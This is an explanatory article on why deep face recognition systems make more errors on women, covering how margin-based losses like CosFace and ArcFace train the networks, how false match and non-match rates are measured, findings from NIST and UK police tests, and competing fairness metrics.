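# Gender accuracy gaps in deep face recognition and the training methods meant to reduce them

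## How a face recognition system is trained and how it makes errors

Face recognition software automatically compares images of faces to identify a person or confirm that they are who they claim to be. It unlocks phones, checks travellers against their passports at border gates, and helps police search collections of photographs. Modern systems use deep neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple computations. Training on example images sets the networks' internal numbers, called weights.

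Face recognition systems usually make more errors on women's faces than on men's. A common measure of this difference is the gender gap, which is men's accuracy minus women's in percentage points. A positive gap means the system is less accurate for women. Many proposed remedies change how engineers train the network. The network does one task in training and a different one in use, and whether these remedies work depends a good deal on that difference.

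### From photograph to embedding

A frame from a surveillance camera holds about 2 million pixel values. A first network, the detector, finds the face in the frame and marks five points: the two eyes, the nose and the two corners of the mouth. In a step called alignment, software then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until those points sit in standard positions, and cuts out a small square. In the system that *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) follows from end to end, the square is 112 by 112 pixels (12,544 in total). A second network, the backbone, turns the square into 512 numbers, called the embedding (some papers call it a template, descriptor or representation). The system compares faces using only their embeddings.

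To compare two faces, the system treats each embedding as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space and computes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. Arrows pointing the same way score 1, arrows at right angles score 0, and opposite arrows score −1. The lengths of the arrows do not affect the score.

This score is used for verification and identification. Verification checks whether two images show the same person. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) gives two everyday examples. A phone stores its owner's embedding at set-up, and a passport chip stores a photograph. In both cases, the system compares a new picture with the stored embedding or photograph and accepts the person if the score is high enough. To identify someone, the system compares one new image, the probe, with a gallery of stored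 images of known people and ranks them by score. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes investigations, where a human reviewer gets a list of the best candidates, from "lights out" identification, where the system reaches the result by itself.

### Training on known people

Engineers usually train the backbone as a classifier, rather than directly on whether two photographs show the same person. They collect many photographs of each of several thousand people and train the network to name the person in every picture. Wang, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent, for example, used 490,000 images of 10,575 people for the smaller of their two training runs in *CosFace* (2018).

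For this task the network needs an extra last layer, called the classification head. The head holds one arrow for each person in the training data, in the same space as the embeddings. Training adjusts the backbone and the head together, so that each image's embedding moves towards the arrow for the person shown and away from the other arrows. Each arrow comes to act as a centre for that person's images.

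What drives the adjustment is the loss, a number that is large when the network does badly and that training pushes down. The older choice, the softmax loss, turns the scores for all the training people into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the right one. Its weakness is that it only rewards correct sorting. An image just on the right side of the line between two people counts as correct, and that leaves little room for people who were never in the training data. CosFace adds a safety distance:

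$$\ell = \log\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq p} \exp\big(s\,[\cos\theta_k-(\cos\theta_p-m)]\big)\Big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss for a single image, and training reduces its average over all the images. The person in the image is $p$, $\theta_p$ is the angle between the image's embedding and that person's centre, and the $\theta_k$ are the angles between the embedding and the centres of all the other people. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right person after the margin is subtracted.

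Cosines only run from −1 to 1. With ten thousand candidates, differences that small would give the right person a tiny probability even with a perfect embedding, so the loss multiplies every cosine by a constant scale $s$ (Wang and colleagues use 64). It also subtracts a margin $m$ from the right person's cosine before the comparison, so an image counts as clearly correct only if its cosine with the right person is at least $m$ higher than its cosine with anyone else.

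Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.6 to its own centre and 0.3 to the only rival. Without a margin, multiplying by a scale of 64 gives scores of 38.4 and 19.2, so the loss is practically zero and the image has almost no effect on training. Subtracting a margin of 0.35 from the correct person's cosine lowers that score to 16, below the rival's 19.2, and the loss rises to about 3.2. Training then keeps pulling the image closer to its centre even though the network already identified it correctly.

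The margin has a large effect on accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared losses using the same training images and 64-layer design, and tested the models against a gallery of more than a million images. The model trained with softmax loss ranked the right person first for 54.85% of probes, compared with 77.11% for the one trained with CosFace, which adds a margin. On two smaller tests, accuracy was lowest with no margin and stopped improving at a margin of 0.35. Training failed to converge above 0.45, so the useful range is fairly narrow.

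ArcFace (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) differs from CosFace only in adding the margin to the angle instead of subtracting it from the cosine, so that $\cos\theta - m$ becomes $\cos(\theta + m)$, usually with $m = 0.5$ radians, or about 29 degrees. The required separation is then the same angle everywhere, whereas a fixed step in the cosine corresponds to a different angle depending on how far the embedding is from its centre. For an embedding 30 degrees from its centre, the two formulas nearly agree, and both reduce the cosine from 0.87 to about 0.52. At 60 degrees, ArcFace reduces it from 0.50 to 0.02, and CosFace only to 0.15. In practice the results are close. In Deng and colleagues' own comparison, ArcFace scored 99.53% and CosFace 99.51% on one standard test, and 95.15% and 94.56% on a harder one with large age differences. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), a survey,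 describes losses of this family as still a dominant approach. ArcFace and CosFace both give every person in the training data the same margin, which some fairness methods change for women.

After training, engineers remove the head, which can only match a face to one of the 10,575 people in the training set. An airport system has to recognize other people, so they keep the backbone, which works on new faces too. Academic tests likewise use people the network has never seen. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained on 9,177 celebrities and tested on 1,000 others. They could measure accuracy on the training images from the head's predictions, but for the test they had to remove the head and compare embeddings.

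The training loss compares embeddings with centres, but in use, as Linghu and colleagues stress, the system compares embeddings only with each other. If a fairness method equalises men and women through the head, that equality is not guaranteed to last after the head is removed.

### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

A genuine score is the similarity of two images of one person, and an impostor score is the similarity of images of two different people. Some impostor scores are higher than some genuine scores, so no threshold separates the two sets perfectly, and the system's owner has to pick one somewhere in the overlap.

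The system can therefore make two kinds of error, and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines a rate for each. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that score at or above the threshold, so the system wrongly takes two people for one. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that score below the threshold, so the system fails to recognise someone.

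Suppose a tester has ten genuine pairs, with scores of 0.82, 0.77, 0.71, 0.66, 0.61, 0.58, 0.52, 0.47, 0.38 and 0.29, and ten impostor pairs, with scores of 0.41, 0.33, 0.24, 0.19, 0.15, 0.11, 0.08, 0.04, −0.02 and −0.07. (The numbers are invented.)

| Threshold | Genuine pairs rejected | FNMR | Impostor pairs accepted | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 0.35 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
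| 0.45 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

Raising the threshold buys fewer false matches with more false non-matches. No setting removes both, and only a better embedding would.

Real systems run at far lower false match rates. In *Analyzing the Impact of Gender Misclassification on Face Recognition Accuracy*, Gbekevi, Achu and colleagues set the threshold of their ArcFace-based matcher at 0.3483, so that one impostor pair in 10,000 would pass among white men. That threshold applies only to their matcher, because each developer has its own score scale. NIST warns against reading a score as the probability of a match.

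The choice of threshold depends on which error does more harm. At a locked door, a false non-match means someone has to try again. In live surveillance, a false match can get an innocent person thrown out of a shop or detained. The two errors also have somewhat different causes. *FRTE Demographics*, a page of results from NIST's regular tests, links false non-matches strongly to poor photographs, while false matches come mainly from similar faces and occur even in pristine images.

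Most systems apply one global threshold to everybody because they usually cannot adjust it to the person in front of the camera. That threshold can produce different error rates for groups whose scores are distributed differently. If every impostor score in the example were 0.05 higher, as could happen for a group whose embeddings lie closer together, a threshold of 0.45 would accept one impostor pair in ten instead of none.

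Rank-1 accuracy, the usual measure for identification in research papers, does not use a threshold. It is the share of probes for which the gallery image with the highest score shows the right person. High accuracy is harder to achieve with a larger gallery, because the result is wrong if even one stranger scores higher than the right person, so rank-1 figures from different galleries are hard to compare. The measure also leaves out people who are not in the gallery, for whom any match is false. Their risk of a false match grows with the gallery too. If comparisons were independent, an FMR of one in 10,000 would give a stranger roughly a 63% chance of matching somebody in a gallery of 10,000.

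Current systems can still perform well in absolute terms. For the 2026 edition of his demonstration, Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first with a high score even when the search photograph showed him in full profile. He expects face search to succeed whenever the algorithm is recent and the images are reasonable, but lists demographics, twins and covered faces among the remaining caveats.

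### Recognising a person and guessing a gender

The best-known result in this area, from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), concerns gender classification, which means guessing from a single face whether a person is a woman or a man. The study tested three commercial products on images of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. These rates do not measure errors in face recognition, which is a different task.

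That is gender classification, which involves no second image, matching or identity. Random guessing would be wrong half the time in gender classification but almost always in a search through a gallery of millions, so the two tasks' error rates should not be compared directly. In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) complain that the press confused the two tasks, with headlines such as "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". They also point out that the parliament images cannot be used for a recognition experiment. The 34.7% figure is also dated. They report that newer Microsoft and Amazon products were wrong on about 4% and 3% of the darker-skinned women, although both companies may have trained on those images by then.

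Qiu and colleagues tested whether photographs that gender classifiers get wrong also cause face recognition errors, using police mugshots, three gender classifiers and two face matchers. Impostor pairs in which one image had the wrong gender guess scored lower than other impostor pairs, which makes a false match less likely. But people whose photographs drew a mix of right and wrong guesses had lower genuine scores, and so more false non-matches. Gbekevi and colleagues then measured false match rates on the same mugshots. When one image in a pair had the wrong guess, the rate fell for women and rose slightly for Black men, from about 0.04% to 0.05%. They conclude that gender classification errors do not cause recognition errors, and for false matches that seems right. The link with false non-matches probably arises because a change of hairstyle or a badly exposed photograph can cause errors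 in both kinds of software.

### What the gender labels record

Researchers need gender labels to measure a gender gap, and many of the training methods need them too, although a matcher can compare two faces without them. These labels are nearly always binary and often record how someone else perceived the person. Buolamwini and Gebru assigned theirs from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and the look of the photograph, and described the people as "perceived as women or men". *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) uses labels from outside reviewers and acknowledges that they cannot infer anyone's gender identity. Official records can also be inconsistent. In NIST's gallery of about 350,000 travellers, 0.2% of people have photographs with conflicting entries for sex, either because they changed the entry or because somebody mistyped it.

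Errors on that scale hardly change an average over thousands of people. The larger problem is that the two gender labels do not fit everyone. *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems* (2025) names transgender, agender, intersex and other non-binary people, and says it studies only two groups because existing datasets have no other labels. Work reviewed in *Much Ado About Gender* (2023) found that gender classifiers do worse on trans and gender non-conforming people. Face matchers may too, but binary labels are not enough to test this. Trans and non-binary people are presumably in the test sets, but the system's errors on them are averaged into the results for "men" and "women", so a system with no measured gender gap could still perform badly for them.

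## How large the gender gap is in tested systems

Most tests since 2002 have found that face recognition works less well for women, but the size of the gap depends on the type of error. With the same threshold for everyone, most of the algorithms in the largest test wrongly matched two different women two to five times as often as two different men. The rate at which algorithms fail to recognise someone differs much less between women and men, and some algorithms do better on women.

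### Tests before deep learning

In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020), Albiero, K.S. and colleagues trace the first report of lower accuracy for women to the 2002 Face Recognition Vendor Test, a US government evaluation. Most results over the next decade also showed lower accuracy for women. A 2009 review of 25 earlier studies found men slightly easier to recognise, but warned that gender effects are often mixed with those of other factors. In one experiment with photographs of 192 men and 159 women, two algorithms did better on men and a third on women.

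NIST evaluated seven matchers in 2010 and found that, at the same false match rate, six rejected a larger share of genuine pairs for women than for men. The evaluators speculated that a camera adjusted to the height of an average man photographs women from a worse angle. Klare and colleagues tested six matchers on mugshot-style photographs in 2012 and found that women's genuine and impostor scores were both worse than men's. They concluded that women are inherently harder to recognise.

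### Women's scores in a deep network

Albiero and colleagues tested whether a deep network has the same weakness by running an ArcFace model on four sets of photographs. Two were sets of police-style mugshots, one of African Americans (8,864 men and 1,500 women) and one of Caucasians (2,132 men and 637 women). The third, from the University of Notre Dame, held good-quality photographs of Caucasians (261 men and 169 women), and the fourth held web images of Asians (911 men and 967 women).

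In all four sets, women had higher average impostor scores than men (the similarity between the network's embeddings of two different people) and lower average genuine scores (the similarity between its embeddings of two pictures of the same person). Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because reducing false matches increases false non-matches, and vice versa.

In the three sets of controlled photographs, the threshold that let through one impostor pair in 100,000 for men let through about one in 10,000 for women, so a system with a single threshold would falsely match women about ten times as often. Testers can miss this difference if they set a separate threshold for each gender, because accuracy then looks almost equal. On the web images, accuracy was much lower for women even with separate thresholds, perhaps because those pictures vary more in pose, expression and makeup.

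To measure both shifts at once, Albiero and colleagues use d-prime, which compares the distance between the average genuine and impostor scores with the spread of the scores. The usual formula is:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_G-\mu_I}{\sqrt{(\sigma_G^2+\sigma_I^2)/2}}$$

Here $\mu_G$ and $\mu_I$ are the average genuine and impostor scores, and $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_I$ are their standard deviations. A higher d-prime means the two sets of scores are easier to separate. The table's last three columns show how much men's d-prime exceeds women's when the test includes only certain photographs.

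| Photographs | Men's d′ | Women's d′ | Difference | Neutral expression | Level head | Visible forehead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American mugshots | 10.32 | 8.70 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| Caucasian mugshots | 9.64 | 8.27 | 1.38 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 1.34 |
| Notre Dame | 11.58 | 10.54 | 1.04 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Asian web images | 4.53 | 3.50 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 1.11 | not tested |

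Women smiled more often in the photographs, so the first control used only faces that both Amazon's and Microsoft's software rated as neutral. This narrowed the difference between women and men in every dataset, most in the Caucasian mugshots, where it fell by a quarter. In the neutral Notre Dame photographs, women's genuine scores were slightly better than men's, but genuine and impostor scores were still harder to separate for women.

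The second control kept only images in which the head was tilted up or down by no more than five degrees. Its results are less certain because Amazon's and Microsoft's tilt estimates often disagreed. The table uses Microsoft's estimates, which seemed more accurate when the researchers looked at some of the images, but the difference also remained in all four sets with Amazon's. For the third control, the researchers used a separate network to measure how much of the forehead region was covered by hair or a hat, and dropped any image where the share reached 10%. They did not try this on the web images, in which the faces are less frontal.

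Each of these filters removes only one possible cause. Applying all of them left too few photographs in most of the sets. In the African-American mugshots, which kept the most women, d-prime was 10.96 for men and 9.48 for women. This difference of 1.48 is only slightly smaller than the original 1.62.

Albiero and colleagues also trained two new networks, each on equal numbers of men and women, with equal numbers of images for each sex. The original model's training data was only about 27% female. Balancing the data helped a little on the Notre Dame photographs, but women's genuine and impostor scores generally remained closer together than men's. These experiments make it unlikely that the gap comes only from smiling, camera height or a shortage of women in the training data. Differences in hairstyle, makeup or face shape may explain more of it, but the experiments do not establish the cause.

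A d-prime difference of 1.6 does not correspond to a fixed number of extra errors, because d-prime describes the bulk of the scores and errors come from the few extreme ones. The tenfold difference in false matches is more useful in practice, although it comes from one model. Albiero and colleagues say that other networks showed a similar pattern but were less accurate overall.

### NIST's tests of commercial algorithms

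*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review from the same two universities, describes a consensus that accuracy is lower for women, who often have higher rates of both false matches and false non-matches. The largest test of commercial software provides stronger evidence for the gap in false matches than for the gap in false non-matches. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings.

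In verification, false match rates were two to five times higher for women than for men. The ratio varied with the algorithm and people's age and country of origin, but most algorithms had a higher rate for women on most datasets. The difference remained even with good photography. Race and country of birth had a larger effect, often changing the false match rate by a factor of ten to a hundred.

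These ratios compare small numbers. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the Security Industry Association, a trade body, cites a NIST example in which the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women, 0.025% for Black men and about 0.01% for white men. The association stresses how low all three rates are. Its point is fair for unlocking a phone, which involves one comparison, but less so for searching a large gallery.

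False non-match rates were also often higher for women, especially in mugshots, but there were so many exceptions that Grother and colleagues reject any universal statement. The differences were smaller and inconsistent in border photographs, and the immigration portraits were of such high quality that there were hardly enough errors to compare. *The Critics Were Wrong*, by the US technology think tank ITIF, notes that several of the top algorithms had lower false negative rates for white women than for white men. False non-match rates varied far more by algorithm than by gender, from below 0.5% to above 10%.

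Grother and colleagues criticise most academic studies for comparing groups at equal false match rates instead of at one shared threshold. Comparing at equal rates hides the extra false matches that a shared threshold produces and misstates the false non-matches. The same objection applies to the 2010 result for the seven matchers. Grother and colleagues also decline to average results over algorithms, because a buyer normally uses only one.

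Results varied more when algorithms searched a gallery. On a collection of 1.6 million mugshots, NIST found higher false positive rates for African-American women with some algorithms, but not all. Grother and colleagues could not detect demographic differences in false positives for search algorithms from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks. By many measures, NEC's was also the most accurate algorithm they had tested. Accurate search is therefore possible without a large gender difference in false positives, though this finding does not rule out differences in missed matches.

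NIST keeps a table of demographic differences for verification algorithms, last updated in March 2025. For each algorithm, it gives the ratio of women's false match rate to men's, using pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The threshold accepts three in 100,000 impostor pairs overall. The table compares false non-matches only by region of birth, so it cannot show whether an algorithm fails to match women more often than men. NIST's separate results for search break down both false alarms and misses by sex and region. In September 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) still described the differences in NIST's latest verification results as persistent.

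In his June 2026 talk, Grother showed that the gap in missed matches can change direction with age. He used a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm to run 3.8 million searches against a gallery of 1.6 million travellers, both balanced by sex and age group. Men were easier to recognise than women except in the teenage years. When the stored photograph showed a young teenager and the new one was taken ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. This gap of −6.8 percentage points favours women, a reversal that an average over all ages would hide.

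Another of Grother's charts gives false alarm rates for dozens of search algorithms. The rates he highlights range from one in 16 searches for East Asian women to about one in 1,300 for East European men. These groups differ in region as well as sex, so the contrast is much larger than a gender gap alone. A system's average rate can be a very poor guide to its rate for women in a particular group.

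### The UK police search system

The UK's official test of its police software found a large difference of this kind. British forces search custody photographs in the Police National Database to identify unknown suspects after an event. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the database's search software, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5, on photographs of 401 volunteers, 203 of them women. The gallery held about 180,000 images, mostly police custody photographs, with equal numbers of women and men from each of three ethnic groups.

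The testers ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who had a photograph in the gallery, and the true positive rate is the share of these that returned that photograph. They ran another 3,914 searches for volunteers who had none, and the false positive rate is the share of these that returned somebody anyway. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, which leaves practically no room for a gender gap in accuracy. Gender differences appeared once the testers set a threshold.

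| Threshold | True positives, women | True positives, men | False positives, women | False positives, men | False positives, Black women | False positives, Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 92.9% | 90.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.6% | 97.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 98.9% | 99.0% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
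| 0.70 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 41.7% | 23.2% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

The widely quoted false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women was measured at the 0.80 threshold, where the rate for Black men was 0.4%. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the system missed about one person in twelve. The 9.9% figure is based on 60 Black women and has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%, which is still far above the men's rate.

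The other ethnic groups did not show this pattern. At a threshold of 0.80, Asian women had a lower false positive rate than Asian men (3.0% against 5.3%), though chance could explain the difference. White women and men both had almost no false positives. The overall gap between women and men at that threshold therefore came mainly from Black women.

A rate per search also differs from a false match rate per comparison. If the comparisons were independent, an average false match rate of only about one in 1.7 million would produce a 9.9% chance of a false positive in a search of 180,000 images. The operational database is about a hundred times larger than the test gallery, so the same threshold would probably produce more false positives there.

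At a threshold of 0.90, the software correctly matched women slightly more often than men, a gender gap of −2.1 points that could easily be chance. Among Black volunteers the difference was larger, 90.1% for women and 83.0% for men, but just short of statistical significance. Black women had more correct matches at one threshold and more false matches at another, as if all their scores were higher. Albiero and colleagues, in contrast, found that women's genuine scores were lower. The pattern here is easier to correct, because a higher threshold for Black women could bring both their correct and false match rates closer to everyone else's.

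A false positive puts people with photographs in the gallery at risk, since the software may offer one of them to the police as a possible suspect. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would be wrongly returned as the top candidate if the probes had the same mix of gender and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the false top candidates, although they account for about 1% of arrests. White men would still be the largest group, at 29%, because so many of the probes would show white men.

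How much this affected real investigations is unclear. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces persuaded the authorities to let them keep a system with known bias after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Police and crime commissioners told DIGIT, a technology news site, that they knew of no harm in any individual case, but attributed this to luck more than design.

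The Home Office has since bought another algorithm and says its bias was not "statistically significant", according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. A small test can miss a real difference. In the Cognitec test, the laboratory judged the variation at 0.85 too small to count as significant, even though Black women had a false positive rate of 1.2% and Black men had no false positives.

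### Forensic comparison of faces

Courts use face comparison as evidence about how probable it is that two images show the same person. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) tested seven open-source recognisers and one commercial system that forensic laboratories use. His clearest result for gender comes from BFW, a set of real photographs of 800 people with equal numbers of women and men in four ethnic groups. He ran six of the open-source recognisers on 1.9 million impostor pairs from this set, each showing two people of the same gender and ethnic group. At a threshold that accepted one impostor pair in 1,000 overall, women's false match rate was 1.7 to 2.7 times men's.

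The commercial system gave a similar ratio, 2.5, on a larger set called FairFace. FairFace does not record who is in each picture, so Geradts could measure only false matches, after removing near-duplicate images. He also tested artificial faces, which let him control the conditions. On artificial passport photographs, differences between groups were negligible for every system. On artificial surveillance-style images and video, women's false match rate was 1.4 times men's. This ratio is weaker evidence of the gap's size, because an image generator can make the faces in one group more alike than real faces are.

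Geradts then adjusted each finished score, without retraining the network, for how strongly the face resembled a fixed set of 600 other faces. On FairFace images degraded to surveillance quality, this reduced the ratio of women's false match rate to men's from between 1.4 and 1.7 to between 1.1 and 1.3. On BFW, however, a version that used only the 100 closest faces slightly increased the ratio, to between 2.1 and 2.7.

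### What the errors do to people

In verification, women's higher false match rate means that, at the same threshold, a woman's phone or passport is less secure against another woman who tries to use it. Grother and colleagues note that almost no impostors try to get through some doors, so the only error that matters in practice there is the false non-match, which usually means the person has to try again.

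Errors have different consequences when a system searches for people on a list. A false positive can lead to an accusation, detention or deportation, while a miss can benefit the person on the list, for example by leaving passport fraud undiscovered. A higher false positive rate for women is therefore a problem for the women themselves, while a higher miss rate is one for the system's operator.

Grother and colleagues consider differences in an algorithm's false positive rate immaterial when police review a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, without a threshold, because every search for someone outside the gallery then returns wrong candidates. The UK test supports this only in part. With no threshold and equal numbers of probes from each group, Black women made up 20% of the wrong top candidates and white men 13%, a much smaller imbalance than the 37% and 4% at a threshold of 0.70.

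Forensic laboratories convert the similarity score into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that score is if the images show the same person than if they show two different people. Geradts found that using a single conversion for everybody overstated the evidence for groups with high impostor scores. The error differed about fivefold between the most and least affected ancestry groups. He does not give a separate figure for women, but their higher false match rates suggest that the evidence may be overstated for them too.

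Grother's talk includes the wrongful arrests of two people in the United States after face searches, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey. Both are men, so their cases are not evidence of a gender gap. The arrests also involved human decisions, since in such investigations people review the candidates the software returns and decide whether to pursue them.

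## How the gap is scored, and why the scores disagree

Researchers usually reduce a system's results for women and men to a single number, and the choice of measure can change which of two systems looks fairer. For identification, the simplest measure is the difference between men's and women's rank-1 accuracy. Cherepanova and colleagues trained an 18-layer and a 152-layer network of the same type and tested them on people who were not in the training data.

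| Network | Men's accuracy | Women's accuracy | Gender gap | Men's errors | Women's errors | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 93.2% | 88.6% | 4.6 points | 6.8% | 11.4% | 1.68 |
| 152 layers | 94.9% | 90.7% | 4.2 points | 5.1% | 9.3% | 1.82 |

The error ratio is women's error rate divided by men's. The deeper network has the smaller gap but the larger ratio. It lowered women's error rate by 2.1 percentage points and men's by 1.7, so the gap shrank. The ratio grew because men's error rate was lower to begin with and fell by a quarter, while women's fell by less than a fifth.

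The difference in accuracy and the ratio of error rates are both correct, but each leaves something out. A difference of 4 points could mean accuracies of 99% for men and 95% for women, where women's error rate is five times men's, or 54% and 50%, where the error rates are nearly the same. A ratio of five could mean error rates of 5% and 1%, or five in a million and one in a million. Using the ratio of accuracies instead of error rates can also change which network looks fairer. Men's accuracy divided by women's is 1.052 for the smaller network and 1.046 for the deeper one, so the deeper network has the smaller gap by this measure but the larger gap by error ratio. Differences in accuracy tend to shrink as systems improve because both groups have fewer errors, so a small difference in a very accurate system is weak evidence of equal treatment. Readers can calculate any of these measures if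 a paper reports both groups' error rates.

Rank-1 accuracy also misses any problem that depends on a threshold, such as the UK police software's high false positive rate for Black women.

### Rank disparity

Rank-1 accuracy treats all wrong results alike, whether the right person came second or five-hundredth. Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, use a measure that takes the size of the miss into account. The rank of an image is the number of images of other people that lie closer to it than any image of the right person, so a correct identification has rank 0. Rank disparity is the absolute difference between the two genders' average ranks:

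$$\left|\frac{1}{N_m}\sum_{x\in\text{men}}\text{Rank}(x)-\frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{x\in\text{women}}\text{Rank}(x)\right|$$

Here $N_m$ and $N_w$ are the numbers of images of men and women. The measure suits investigations in which a human reviewer reads down a list of candidates, because a near miss still puts the right person near the top. But a few very bad misses can dominate the average. Suppose a system fails on ten of 100 men's images, each time with one stranger ahead of the right person, which gives men an average rank of 0.1. It fails on only five of 100 women's images, four with one stranger ahead and the fifth with 96, which gives women an average rank of 1.0. Women have the higher accuracy, 95% against 90%, but the worse average rank, and the rank disparity is 0.9. Because the measure is an absolute value, it would also be 0.9 if the two averages were swapped.

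Overall accuracy is a poor guide to rank disparity. Dooley and colleagues found that among networks with error rates below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.113 on one dataset and 0.291 on another.

### Error rates at a threshold

Papers on verification often fix the false match rate (FMR), for example at one in 1,000, and report the true match rate (TMR), the share of genuine pairs that the system accepts. TMR is 100% minus the false non-match rate (FNMR). Subtracting women's TMR from men's shows how much more often the system fails to recognise women, but it does not account for false matches. Men and women can have the same TMR even if the system falsely matches women three times as often.

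Linghu and colleagues, who propose a training loss called DeSCon, therefore score the two kinds of error separately. Their measure for false matches is the false positive differential (FPD). It uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For $D$ groups, all judged at one global threshold, it is:

$$\text{FPD}=\frac{D}{D-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|\text{FMR}_i-\text{FMR}_j|}{2D^2\,\overline{\text{FMR}}}$$

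The bar marks the average over the groups. For two groups, women and men, the formula reduces to the difference between their rates divided by the sum. If men's FMR is 1 in 10,000 and women's is 3 in 10,000, the FPD is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the rates are equal, and 1 means every false match occurs in one group. The false negative differential (FND) applies the same formula to FNMR.

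For two groups, the Gini score rescales the ratio of their error rates, so that a ratio of $r$ becomes a score of $(r-1)/(r+1)$. The ratios of two to five that NIST found for most algorithms correspond to scores from 0.33 to 0.67. Like the ratio, the score does not depend on how common the errors are. Rates of 1 and 3 in a million give the same score, 0.5, as rates of 1 and 3 in a hundred. The score also does not show which gender has the higher rate.

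The score also depends on how the tester divides people into groups. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors, which have a Gini score of 0.25. Merging the two groups with 5 errors leaves two groups with 10 each, and the score falls to 0. Comparing all women with all men can also hide a larger gap. In the UK police test at a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rates were 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, which give a Gini score of 0.43. Among Black people alone, the rates were 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men, and the score is 0.92.

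### Combining both errors in one score

Some researchers want a single score that covers both false matches and false non-matches. Howard and colleagues compared three such scores, using NIST's error rates for 126 algorithms and eight groups defined by race and sex. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate finds the largest difference between groups in each kind of error, takes a weighted average of the two differences, and subtracts it from 1. The Inequity Rate uses ratios between groups instead of differences, raises each ratio to the power of its weight, and multiplies the results. Howard and colleagues' own measure, GARBE, is a weighted average of the Gini scores for the two kinds of error.

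The invented example below shows how differently the scores behave. In it, men's FMR is 1 in 10,000, the FNMR is 2% for men and 3% for women, and both kinds of error have equal weight.

| Measure | Score for equal error rates | Women's FMR 3 in 10,000 | Women's FMR 30 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Discrepancy Rate | 1 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Inequity Rate | 1 | 2.12 | 6.71 |
| GARBE | 0 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

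A tenfold rise in false matches of women hardly changes the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, because false match rates are so small that even large relative differences between them are tiny compared with differences in false non-match rates. In the real data, more than 95% of its scores lay between 0.9 and 1, and false matches supplied half of the typical score only when their weight reached 0.99. The Inequity Rate does respond to such a rise, but it has no upper limit and is undefined if one group has no errors. *Review of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition* (Kotwal and Marcel, 2025) reports that NIST has tried several changes to make such ratios more stable, such as dividing the worst group's rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates.

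Even a good measure of equality doesn't measure accuracy. Howard and colleagues point out that a system that rejects every pair has an FMR of 0% and an FNMR of 100% for everybody, so it is perfectly equal but useless. They recommend plotting equality against overall error and discarding any algorithm that another one beats on both, which left nine of the 126 algorithms. Among those nine, the most accurate rejected about 0.22% of genuine pairs and had a GARBE score of 0.54, while another rejected 0.38% and scored 0.37, so the choice between them depends on the use.

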